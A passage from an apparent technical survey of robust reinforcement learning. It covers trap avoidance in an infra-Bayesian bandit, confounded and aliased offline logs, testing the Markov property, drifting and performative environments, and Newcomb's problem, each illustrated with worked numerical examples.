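The benchmark is also lower than the best fixed choice in hindsight, the usual benchmark for adversarial problems. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some robust MDPs, regret against that usual benchmark grows exponentially with episode length.

Low regret also does not rule out disasters. The regret bounds assume that rewards lie in a fixed range, and they grow in proportion to that range. If an ordinary round earns up to 1 and a disaster reduces reward by 1,000, a bound of √N times the range comes to about 100,000 over 10,000 rounds, which would allow 100 disasters.

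Traps, mistakes that the agent can never undo, are a more basic problem. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers them as part of ordinary reinforcement learning theory, before introducing credal sets, which do not remove them. Suppose again that breakages are permanent. Under one hypothesis fast running is harmless, and under another the first fast step destroys the machine. An agent that ever runs fast loses all its remaining reward under the second hypothesis, and one that never does gives up half its reward under the first, so no policy has low regret under both. An algorithm that, like IUCB, begins with the most favourable hypothesis would run fast. The bandit and episodic results avoid this problem because each round starts afresh.

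### The trap bandit

An agent can avoid a trap without learning about it if it takes the worst case over a union that includes the trap. Aryal and colleagues tested this with two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world there is nothing else to discover. In a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of that loss on each pull of the 0.7 arm.

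The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary weights on which arm gives more reward, but combines safe and risky worlds in a union without weighting them. The Bayesian agents put a prior weight on the world being risky. Some are greedy and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling, which acts on a model drawn at random from the posterior. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the true world.

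| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
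| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

With a badly wrong prior, the greedy Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, while finding out which arm was which, and then avoided it. In mostly safe worlds, the same caution made it choose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 in reward each time. By a rough calculation from these figures, avoiding the higher-reward arm gives a better average reward only if more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

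The agent's regret in safe worlds grows linearly. This is consistent with the √N theorems, which compare the agent's reward with what can be guaranteed across the union of safe and risky worlds. That guarantee is only 0.3 per pull, and the agent gets almost exactly that.

Both agents' hypotheses included risky worlds, so the experiment tests a wrong prior rather than a missing model. With the right prior, the greedy Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian one. The infra-Bayesian agent's protection probably came more from the max-min rule than from the new way of updating, since a bandit has no states and requires little planning. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented this agent only for stateless problems with short lists of hypotheses.

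If neither agent had listed the risky worlds, the union would have contained only safe ones, and the infra-Bayesian agent would have chosen the higher-reward arm too. A broader credal hypothesis could allow an unforeseen loss on any arm. As with the catch-all state, however, this would change the agent's choice only if the designer had a reason to allow larger or more frequent losses on the trapped arm than on the other.

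## Hidden variables and states that look alike

Every kernel in an uncertainty set relies on the Markov assumption, but real records often omit something that affects the next state, such as the weather or what happened an hour ago. The environment can then lie outside even the widest set of MDPs on the recorded states.

### A driver who could see the road

Suppose driving fast gives a reward of 1 on a dry road and −5 on a wet one, driving slowly gives 0.6 on either, and 10% of trips are on wet roads. An agent that cannot tell whether the road is wet gets an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 by driving fast, so it should drive slowly.

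The agent learns from the log of a human driver who could see the road and drove fast only when it was dry. The log lists speeds and rewards but not road conditions, and every fast trip in it earned 1. With n fast trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval whose lower end is 8.15/√n below the average. After 100 fast trips, the lower end is 0.19 and the agent drives slowly. After about 415, the lower end passes 0.6 and the agent switches to driving fast. After 10,000, the lower end is 0.92, but the agent's actual average reward is 0.4.

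Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden variable, the confounder, influences both the logged action and its result. The records are accurate and the roads have not changed, but the driver chose to go fast only on dry roads. As with the poisoned log, adding more records only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment depends partly on a patient's mood or social circumstances, which the records omit. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) measured the damage from confounding with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time. Under realistic confounding, policies learned from the observational data by ordinary methods did harm when tested on the trial data.

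Ordinary pessimism does not help, because it penalizes scarce data and the log has plenty of fast trips. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that CQL, a widely used pessimistic method, could not handle confounded logs when learning values. Using a confounded log can even be worse than having no log. In a simulation in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023), an agent that trusted a confounded log and then kept learning by trial had more than ten times the regret of an agent that started without a log.

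### Aliasing without confounding

If the logged driver could not see the road either, 10% of the fast trips were on wet roads and the average reward for fast trips was 0.4, so the agent correctly drives slowly. It still treats two different situations as one state (state aliasing), but the logged average is right as long as the mix of wet and dry roads stays the same.

When a share w of roads is wet, driving fast earns 1 − 6w on average, which beats 0.6 only if w is below 6.7%. If 5% of the roads in an agent's summer log were wet, the agent drives fast and expects to earn 0.7. In a winter when 20% of roads are wet, it earns −0.2. In longer problems, the agent can change the share of wet roads it meets through its own choices, for example by taking a mountain route where it rains more often.

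Some aliasing is harmless. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that an agent can plan with merged states even if the merged process is not an MDP, as long as each action has the same optimal value in all the situations merged into a given state.

When the values differ, the designer can let the adversary choose the mix, as Petrik and Subramanian do in *RAAM*. Their adversary can reweight the original states inside each merged state, as long as the absolute differences from the nominal weights sum to at most ω. Setting ω = 0 fixes the mix, and ω = 2 allows any mix. For the summer log, ω = 0.3 lets the adversary raise the wet share to at most 20%, and the agent drives slowly. The computed value is a lower bound on the policy's real value if the policy's real mix lies within the allowed range in every merged state.

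Let ε be the smallest error with which a function that is constant on each merged state can match the optimal values. Compared with the best policy that acts alike throughout each merged state, the loss is at most

- 4γε/(1 − γ)² with a fixed, uniform mix
- 2ε/(1 − γ) with ω = 2.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 36 and 2. If no reward exceeds 1, the maximum value is 10, so only the robust bound of 2 is informative. But the adversary needs a record of the original states to reweight them, so the method suits a designer who merged states for convenience and cannot help if the log contains no data on the road.

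### When the past matters

Now suppose the road stays wet or dry for a whole day, and the agent makes ten trips a day. On the first trip, driving fast has a 10% chance of earning −5. After a fast first trip, that chance is 1 for the rest of the day if the trip earned −5, and 0 otherwise. A kernel whose only state is "about to drive" gives the same chance on every trip, so no such kernel matches the true environment.

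A kernel with a 10% chance of a skid still predicts the right average over many days. Within a day it can be badly wrong. After a skid, it predicts an average reward of 0.4 for the next fast trip, which is certain to earn −5. Planning with this kernel also misses the best policy, which is to drive fast once, remember the result and then choose a speed. That policy earns 0.90 a trip on average.

Adding memory to the state is the natural fix when the designer knows what the agent needs to remember. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) gives an example in which remembering the first observation is enough. Finding the best memoryless policy, which reacts only to the current observation, is NP-complete in general.

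A designer who doesn't know how the past affects the environment can give the adversary a memory, so that it can choose different transition probabilities each time the agent returns to a state. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) recommend considering such an adversary when hidden variables make an environment seem to depend on its history. For sa-rectangular sets, they prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the same max-min value whether or not the agent and the adversary remember the past.

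An ordinary robust planner's guarantee therefore still holds in an environment that is not an MDP, provided the real next-state probabilities lie in the uncertainty set after every history. This can require a very wide set. When the weather lasts all day, the set has to allow a skid with probability 1, so the worst case for a fast trip is −5.

With other uncertainty sets, an adversary with memory can prevent the agent from learning. On the panel where one of two buttons always works, an agent with memory could guarantee 4.29. If the adversary can change which button works between presses, the agent's memory doesn't help and the guarantee falls to 2.37.

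Giving the adversary memory does not correct for confounding in the log either. The chance of a skid estimated from the careful driver's log is zero, so a total variation ball around that estimate needs a radius of at least 0.1 to include the true distribution, and nothing in the log shows that the radius must be this large.

### Limiting the hidden variable's influence

A sensitivity model is an assumption about how strongly the hidden variable affected the logged choices. For example, a less careful driver might drive fast on 80% of dry trips and 30% of wet ones, or 75% of all trips. Only 4% of the fast trips are on wet roads, so their average reward is 0.76, and an agent that relies on this figure drives fast.

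Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive the exact correction when the hidden variable is memoryless, meaning that it does not depend on the past once the current recorded state is known. Each logged result needs the weight

(overall probability of the logged action) / (its probability given the hidden variable).

Wet trips get a weight of 0.75/0.3 = 2.5, and dry trips get 0.75/0.8 = 0.94. These weights bring the wet share back to 10% and the average to 0.4.

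The designer cannot calculate these weights without knowing which trips were wet, but can limit them. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the hidden variable changes the odds of any action by at most a factor Λ in either direction. The driver's odds of going fast are 3 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 on dry roads and 3 to 7 on wet ones, so the smallest valid Λ is 7. If π is the overall probability of the action, every weight then lies between

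π + (1 − π)/Λ and π + Λ(1 − π).

The robust set contains every kernel whose probabilities equal the logged ones multiplied by factors in this range. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that this set contains the true kernel if the hidden variable is memoryless and Λ is large enough. The worst case is a weighted average of the mean logged result and the mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of results, so it is easy to compute.

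| Λ assumed | Largest wet share in the set | Worst case for driving fast | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 4% | 0.76 | fast |
| 3 | 6% | 0.64 | fast |
| 7 | 10% | 0.40 | slow |
| 15 | 18% | −0.08 | slow |

Whether the uncertainty set contains the true environment now depends on Λ, which cannot be determined from the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest removing each recorded variable in turn and measuring how far the odds move. In hospital records of sepsis patients, the 99th percentile of these shifts was 2.48. A designer can then argue that no hidden variable is likely to matter more than the strongest recorded one. This argument is plausible for a detailed medical record but would be weak for a log that lists only speeds and rewards.

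No finite Λ fits the careful driver, who never drove fast on a wet road. The uncertainty set also cannot include a skid, because skids have probability zero in the log and multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. A cruder bound still works. Fast trips made up 90% of the log and earned 1 each, and driving fast on the other 10% would have earned at least −5, so driving fast on every trip earns at least 0.4 on average. For the less careful driver, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of −0.68, far below the true value of 0.4.

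More data does not correct a Λ that is too small, because the learned policy approaches the best one for the chosen Λ. Its error relative to that policy shrinks as 1/√n if the log has good coverage and the function class is nearly Bellman complete.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou also tested the method on simulated patients with a persistent hidden condition, which breaks the memoryless assumption. Giving a moderate treatment throughout scored 0. Ordinary learning always chose an aggressive treatment and scored −2.34. The robust method scored −1.82 with Λ = 4, and −1.57 when the state also included the previous observation. The better score closed only a third of the gap between ordinary learning and the moderate treatment, even though Λ = 4 was about twice the value the simulated doctors' choices required.

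Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of limit, called Γ, to bound the long-run average reward of a given policy. Their bounds are sharp. Every value between them is the policy's true value in some environment that fits the data and the assumptions, so narrowing the interval would require more assumptions. Kallus and Zhou rule out hidden variables that past actions influence, because the bounds might otherwise have to be "exponentially conservative".

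*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two medical applications in which bounds that allowed confounding at a single decision could still rank policies when the confounding strength Γ was above 5. Bounds that allowed confounding at every decision were already uninformative when Γ was near 1.5. A factor of 1.5 per step compounds to about 58 over ten steps.

### Using proxies for what the log omits

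A designer may be able to remove the bias if the log contains indirect signs of the hidden variable. Suppose the less careful driver's log also contains a rain forecast and a tyre sensor's reading, neither of which the agent will have. Rain was forecast for 70% of wet trips and 20% of dry ones. The sensor read "slippery" on 80% of wet trips and 10% of dry ones.

Among fast trips, the average reward is 0.24 when rain was forecast and 0.91 when it was not. The designer looks for two scores, one for each sensor reading, whose average over the fast trips in each forecast group equals that group's average reward. The scores are −6.71 for "slippery" and 1.86 for "not slippery". The sensor reports "slippery" on 17% of all trips, fast and slow, so the average score over all trips is 0.17 × (−6.71) + 0.83 × 1.86 = 0.40, which is the true value of driving fast.

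The scores form what Lu, Min and colleagues call a bridge function. They extend the idea to partially observable MDPs, where a hidden state produces the observations and the logged policy could see that state. Past and current observations serve as the two proxies. For each policy, their algorithm builds a confidence region of bridge functions that fit the data, takes the lowest value in the region, and picks the policy for which this is highest. Apart from constants, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

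H √C × ( √(L/n) + ε^(1/4) ),

where H is the number of steps, C measures how well the log covers the best policy, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of functions and policies. ε is the mean squared error in fitting the bridge functions, so even an error of 0.0001 enters the bound as 0.1.

The method replaces Λ with assumptions about the proxies. For a given road condition, the sensor's reading must not depend on the driver's choice or the forecast, and the forecast may affect the reward only through the driver's speed. The proxies also need enough distinct values, so a sensor with two readings would not suffice if roads could be wet, dry or icy. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that designers cannot verify such conditions, and that the estimation is statistically difficult. In the example, the sensor reports "slippery" on 19% of fast trips with a rain forecast and 11% of fast trips without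 one. The calculation divides by the small difference between these rates, which magnifies errors in the average rewards about 13 times.

Recent work applies related ideas to other gaps in the logs. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine logs from several places when no single log is enough. For a single decision and simple linear classes, their loss shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. The designer must specify which causal mechanisms differ between places, and the confidence sets do not account for a mistake in that specification. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, evaluate policies from logs that contain only noisy versions of the actions, using the next state as a proxy for the true action.

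### Testing the Markov property on a log

If the recorded state is sufficient, earlier records should not improve predictions of the next state. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another works backwards to predict the previous state and action.
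2. The test multiplies the two models' errors together and averages the products over the log. If the Markov property holds, the average should be close to zero.
3. It repeats this for gaps of different lengths and for 100 random pairs of wave-shaped transformations of the data, which can reveal dependence that a simple correlation would miss.
4. It rejects the Markov property if the largest average exceeds a threshold found by simulation.

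The average stays centred on zero if either model is right, so errors in the other matter less. Shi and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the log grows, provided both models learn fast enough and the logged actions depended only on the current recorded state.

They applied the test to hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. It rejected states built from one, two or three hours of measurements, with p-values of at most 0.001. For four hours the p-value was 0.068, above their cutoff of 0.01, so they stopped there. Policies based on four hours also had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The choice depends partly on the cutoff, since the test would have rejected four hours too at a cutoff of 0.1.

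Shi and colleagues also simulated a game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors and the agent hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. Including any finite number of past sounds in the state does not make this process Markov. With 50 to 200 games of 20 steps and a 10% false alarm rate, the test detected this well over half the time in nearly every setting. It did worse with fewer games and when the state included more past sounds, so passing the test on a small log is weak evidence that the process is Markov.

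Even a perfect test of the Markov property would miss the confounding in the driving log if the weather is drawn independently for each trip. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under regularity conditions, the recorded process is Markov exactly when the hidden variable is memoryless. Passing the test can therefore support the memoryless assumption behind their robust set, but gives no information about Λ. An agent that has started driving can compare its rewards with the promised value, which is impossible with the log alone.

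Day-long weather should be easier to detect, but a test of next states and rewards would also miss it in the careful driver's log. The speed fully determines the reward in that log, so past records add nothing to the prediction. The only trace of the weather is in the driver's choices, because slow trips come in day-long runs. Finding it requires testing whether past records predict the action, and Shi and colleagues' method assumes they do not.

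Bruns-Smith and Zhou's own check measures how much each additional past observation improves predictions of the next state. In the sepsis records, the first two helped and the next two showed no clear benefit. The check's confidence limits indicate that a third would reduce the prediction error by at most 2.4%, which is more informative than a failure to reject. However, fewer records match each longer history, and in the worst case the effective amount of data falls exponentially with the number of past observations in the state.

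## Environments that change or react after deployment

A log describes the environment at the time of recording. After deployment, the environment may change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as wear, or because people and other systems adjust to what the agent does.

### Drift inside the set

The worst-case guarantee covers some drift, because its proof works one step at a time and doesn't need the true probabilities to stay the same. If the machine's p varies between 0.02 and 0.08, the guarantee of 5.81 still holds.

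Grand-Clément proves that, for sa-rectangular sets, a policy's worst case over kernels that vary in time equals its worst case over fixed ones, so this protection requires no extra pessimism. Against a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is an MDP, so the adversary can do its worst by making the same choice whenever the same situation recurs. For the machine, that choice is p = 0.08 at every step.

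The equality can fail when the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states, because those links apply only within a single kernel. In the drone example, the worst-case chance of completing the trip is 0.36 if the wind stays the same for both flights. If the wind can change direction between them, the worst-case chance falls to 0.20, the same as for the product set.

Grand-Clément gives a more extreme example with two states, in which the system earns 1 each time it stays in the same state. Each kernel in the set sends the system from either state to the first with probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, every fixed λ gives a return of at least about 4.99. An adversary that alternates between λ = 0 and λ = 1, starting with 0, makes the system move at every step, so the return is 0. The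 higher guarantee from a linked set therefore holds only if the common cause, here λ, stays constant.

An agent can also learn about a kernel that stays fixed, as with the two-button panel. Wang and colleagues found that the robust Bellman equation tends to fail when an agent with memory can work out which kernel it faces.

### Drift out of the set

Suppose a plant replaces each machine that breaks, and the supplier's quality is declining. New machines have p = 0.05 at the start, and the value for new machines rises by 0.01 each month. The agent keeps its original uncertainty set for p, 0.02 to 0.08.

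| Month | p | Value of running fast | Promise of 5.81 kept? | Better than slow running (5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 6.90 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5.81 | yes, exactly | yes |
| 4 | 0.09 | 5.52 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.11 | 5.03 | no | yes |
| 7 | 0.12 | 4.81 | no | no |
| 12 | 0.17 | 3.95 | no | no |

A fixed uncertainty set that covered the whole year would have to reach 0.17. The agent would then run every machine slowly from the first day, which would cost 1.90 per machine at the start.

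An uncertainty set that grows with time avoids most of this loss. If the designer knows that p rises by at most 0.01 a month, the upper end of the set after t months is 0.08 + 0.01t. The agent runs fast for the first three months and slowly from month 4, which is three months earlier than necessary, but its guarantee holds throughout.

The designer now has to know how fast p can change. If the designer assumes a limit of 0.005 a month, the true p leaves the set in month 7, but the agent switches to slow running that same month, so the original margin is still enough. If the assumed limit is 0.002, the agent runs the machines fast until month 16, and in month 15 it earns 3.57 per machine when it could have earned 5.

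*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) introduces RATS (risk-averse tree search), which plans for the worst case in an environment that changes at a bounded rate. The paper assumes that the agent knows the current model, called a snapshot, exactly. It also assumes that the next-state probabilities move by at most L per unit of time in Wasserstein distance, with a similar limit on rewards. RATS searches a tree of possible futures and, at a point t steps ahead, takes the worst case over a ball of radius L × t around the snapshot. The worst transition kernel in that ball moves as much probability as the radius allows to the least valuable next state. After each real step, the agent gets a new snapshot and plans again.

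Strictly, each future model should lie within L of the one before it. Lecarpentier and Rachelson drop this requirement because it makes the search too hard, and limit only each model's distance from the snapshot. This admits some histories that change too fast, which adds caution, but it still includes every history that L allows. The search still takes a lot of computation, because each further step of depth multiplies the work by the number of states times the number of actions.

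One test of RATS used a grid with a goal on either side of the start and holes along the way. The right-hand goal is nearer, but either side may become slippery over time. A planner that treats the current environment as permanent always heads right, and does badly if the right side becomes slippery. RATS goes left, and its return depends much less on which side changes. It also had the highest average return over the worst 5% of runs, beating even a planner that knew the future transition kernels, because that planner maximizes the average over all runs.

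An uncertainty set that grows at a limited rate does not account for sudden change. If the plant switches suppliers and p jumps from 0.05 to 0.3 overnight, a set that grows by 0.01 a month will not contain the new value for almost two years. The plant can learn the new p only by watching machines break, whereas an agent with an up-to-date model of the environment would correct itself.

### A rate limit inside a fixed set

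In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) use a rate limit to make the agent less cautious. Their uncertainty set is a fixed range of physical parameters, such as a pendulum's mass and length. An ordinary robust agent plans as if these could jump across the whole range between one step and the next, but Zouitine and colleagues let the adversary change them by at most L per step. The method still assumes that the parameters stay in the range, and it also assumes that they change no faster than this limit.

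Adding the current parameters to the state keeps the Bellman update valid. The convergence proof covers an agent that can observe those parameters. The experiments also included agents that see only the ordinary state, for which the proof gives no guarantee.

The tests used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. With L = 0.001, a parameter takes at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent trained without robustness and 1 is the score of M2TD3, a standard robust method. Each column has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

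| Method | Worst case, slow change | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training on random parameters | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with rate limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with rate limit, parameters visible | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The rate limit greatly improved performance under slow change and on average. Results varied widely between robots, despite the tie in the middle column. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the rate-limited agent scored −0.06 in the fixed worst case, no better than the agent with no robust training. Zouitine and colleagues also tested random changes with a rate limit 100 times larger than in training, and their agents still beat the standard ones. This suggests the agents may tolerate a misjudged rate, but random changes are much milder than the worst ones, and the test doesn't show what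 happens when the parameters drift out of the range.

### Forecasting performance

In two 2020 papers, *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* and *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Yash Chandak and colleagues forecast a policy's performance without modeling how the kernel changes. They reweight old records to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed at each past date, fit a curve to these estimates, and extend it into the future. The second paper adds confidence limits, and its method replaces the current policy only when the forecast supports the new one with high confidence.

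For the plant, the values of fast running in months 0 to 3 are 6.90, 6.49, 6.13 and 5.81. A straight line through them predicts 5.07 for month 5 and 4.71 for month 6, so the agent would switch to slow running in month 6, one month early. The predictions are too low because the true curve flattens out, and here that error is on the safe side. Instead of assuming that the uncertainty set contains the true environment, this method assumes that performance follows a trend of the chosen shape. If a bad batch with p = 0.3 arrives in month 4, the forecast for that month is 5.43 but the agent gets 2.70.

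### When the environment reacts to the policy

Now suppose that quality is steady, but the plant's maintenance staff have limited hours and fast machines need more of their time. The agent picks one speed for each machine. If it runs a share q of them fast, each fast machine breaks with probability

p = 0.05 + 0.25q.

The engineer's log comes from a period when nearly all machines ran slowly, with a few fast ones as a test. It correctly shows p close to 0.05, and the agent's set of 0.02 to 0.08 contains the true value when the agent makes its plan. The plan is sound for that environment, but the agent then runs every machine fast, which raises p to 0.3, outside the set. Each machine earns 2.70 instead of the promised 5.81.

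Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a general model of such cases. ("Performative" comes from earlier work on predictions that change what they predict.) Deploying a policy π produces an MDP M(π), whose kernel and rewards both depend on π. Write V(π′, M(π)) for the value of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. Two kinds of policy then matter:

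- A performatively optimal policy maximizes V(π, M(π)), the return it gets after the environment has reacted to it.
- A performatively stable policy is the best response to its own environment, so no other policy π′ has a higher V(π′, M(π)).

The stable and optimal policies are the same in an ordinary MDP, but they differ for the plant. A stable agent must be indifferent between the two speeds, which happens at p = 1/9, when 24% of machines run fast. The average return is then 5.00, no better than running every machine slowly. The optimal share is 11%, with an average return of 5.10. At that share a fast machine is worth 5.87, so an agent that took p as given would run more machines fast until the advantage disappeared.

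### Retraining until it settles

The usual response to a changed environment is to collect new data and train again. In the plant, retraining never converges to one policy. When the agent trains on data with p = 0.05, it runs everything fast, which raises p to 0.3. It then retrains and runs everything slowly, which lowers p to 0.05 again. The guarantee fails for every second policy, the one that runs everything fast.

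Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges under two conditions. The first, called sensitivity, is that the kernel and rewards change by at most ε_p and ε_r times the change in the policy's visit counts. The second is a regularizer, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts, which stops the policy from swinging between extremes. With S states, λ must satisfy

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

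The effect appears in the plant with a simpler penalty, where the agent subtracts 6q² from its average return. Over successive rounds of retraining, the share of fast running is 16%, 4%, 12% and 7%, and it settles at about 9%. The return there is 5.09, which is better than at the stable policy, but only because this penalty happens to discourage fast running.

The theorem requires far more than that. With two states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.01, λ has to exceed about 34,000, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. The penalty would then determine almost the whole policy. Much weaker penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when a small change in the learner's policy could flip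 their response.

Several later papers extend the convergence result. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends it to linear MDPs, and *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same model with corrupted data. Rank and colleagues let the environment adjust gradually. This is realistic but makes testing harder, because a short trial of fast running will look excellent if maintenance takes months to deteriorate.

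These methods all aim at a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm compares the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and uses the differences to decide how to change the policy. The proof assumes that the environment reacts smoothly, that the regularizer is strong enough, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The plant violates the last assumption because a machine that always runs slowly never reaches the broken state. Comparing policies also requires deploying them, including the bad ones.

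### Stability without smooth reactions

Other agents often react abruptly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the sensitivity condition and lets the learner deploy a mixture, drawing one policy at random for each episode. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have done better on average in the environments the mixture produced, and locally stable if no small change of policy would have helped. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability however the environment reacts, but that global stability can be impossible.

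His example is a chain of steps that the agent has to survive. In the version with two steps and two actions, one action is safe and the other is fatal. The same action is safe at both steps, and the environment always picks the arrangement that is worse for the deployed policy. Surviving is worth 8.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Under a mixture of two nearly random policies, one leaning slightly towards each action, each arrangement occurs half the time and the agent survives with probability 1/4, for a return of 2.03. Changing the choice at one step gains nothing on average, but an agent that always took the first action would have survived half the time in those same environments, for a return of 4.05. The mixture is therefore locally but not globally stable. Mandal's theorem implies that every mixture leaves a gap of at least 0.5.

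The policy with the predicted return of 4.05 would not achieve it in reality. If the agent always took the first action, the environment would make that action fatal and the return would be 0. A pessimistic agent that treats both arrangements as possible and chooses its action from the current state alone acts at random, with a worst-case return of 2.03. This is also the performatively optimal return for such policies, because the environment here behaves like the adversary in the max-min rule.

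### Why old data cannot bound the reaction

If a second plant is never short of maintenance and its p stays at 0.05 whatever the agent does, it produces the same log as the first plant while nearly all machines run slowly. Neither more records nor better coverage would help tell the plants apart. Even if the log contains many fast steps from test machines, it only shows the effects of running fast under the old policy, and the agent needs to know how those effects would change under the new one.

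Mandal makes the same point with an example in which one action is secretly different from the rest. The ordinary actions succeed half the time. The hidden action succeeds with probability 0.55 if the policy uses it less than half the time, and 0.45 otherwise. The learner sees only runs of the policies it has deployed. With 100 actions and at most about 400 runs, any algorithm has an expected stability gap of at least 0.11 for some choice of the hidden action.

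To get a guarantee, the designer has to assume a limit on how the environment reacts. The simplest assumption is that the uncertainty set contains M(π) for every policy π the agent might choose. The ordinary proof then applies, because the kernel the agent faces is in the set. For the plant, the set has to extend to p = 0.3, so the agent runs everything slowly and falls only 0.10 short of the optimum.

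Mandal uses a condition of this kind, called bounded transition range, which requires every kernel the environment can produce to lie within ε_P of some reference kernel, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The reaction can be arbitrarily abrupt within that range. Under this condition, his learning rule reaches global stability up to an error of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With a discount factor of 0.9, this error is below 1 only if ε_P is under about 0.0011, so the bound gives little information about a plant where p can move by 0.25.

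The uncertainty set can also depend on the policy. If the designer knows that p rises by at most 0.25 for each unit of q, the set for a policy with share q includes values of p only up to 0.08 + 0.25q. The best guarantee is then 5.02, with 6% of machines running fast, and the agent actually gets 5.08. If the designer wrongly assumes a slope of 0.05, the agent runs 30% of machines fast and gets 4.91, below the calculated guarantee of 5.12. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) applies this kind of set to people who alter their data to get a better decision from a classifier. The range of manipulations that the classifier has to withstand is an explicit function of the classifier.

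### Environments that predict the policy

In the plant, p rises only after the agent has started running machines fast. Other environments react to a prediction of what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

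In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the agent's policy. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, agents that learn the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may not converge to an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if its actions look best given the environment's response to that policy, which makes it much like a performatively stable policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable because an agent known to do so finds the closed box empty and gains $1,000 by also taking the open one. An agent known to take only the closed box would find $1 million in it but could gain another $1,000 by taking both, so that policy is not ratifiable. With a perfect predictor, the ratifiable policy earns $1,000 and the optimal one earns $1 million.

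In Newcomb's problem, a pessimistic agent takes both boxes if its uncertainty set consists of two fixed environments, one with the closed box full and one with it empty. It receives the $1,000 it was guaranteed, and its set includes the box's actual contents. But it gets $999,000 less than it would have by taking only the closed box, because neither model connects the contents to the agent's policy. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues, which can represent that connection, took one box.

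## Detecting at runtime that every model in the set is wrong

Once an agent starts to act, it can compare its observations with what the models in its uncertainty set predict. A posterior over those models is unsuitable for detecting that all of them are wrong, because it only ranks them against each other and can assign nearly all the probability to a false one.

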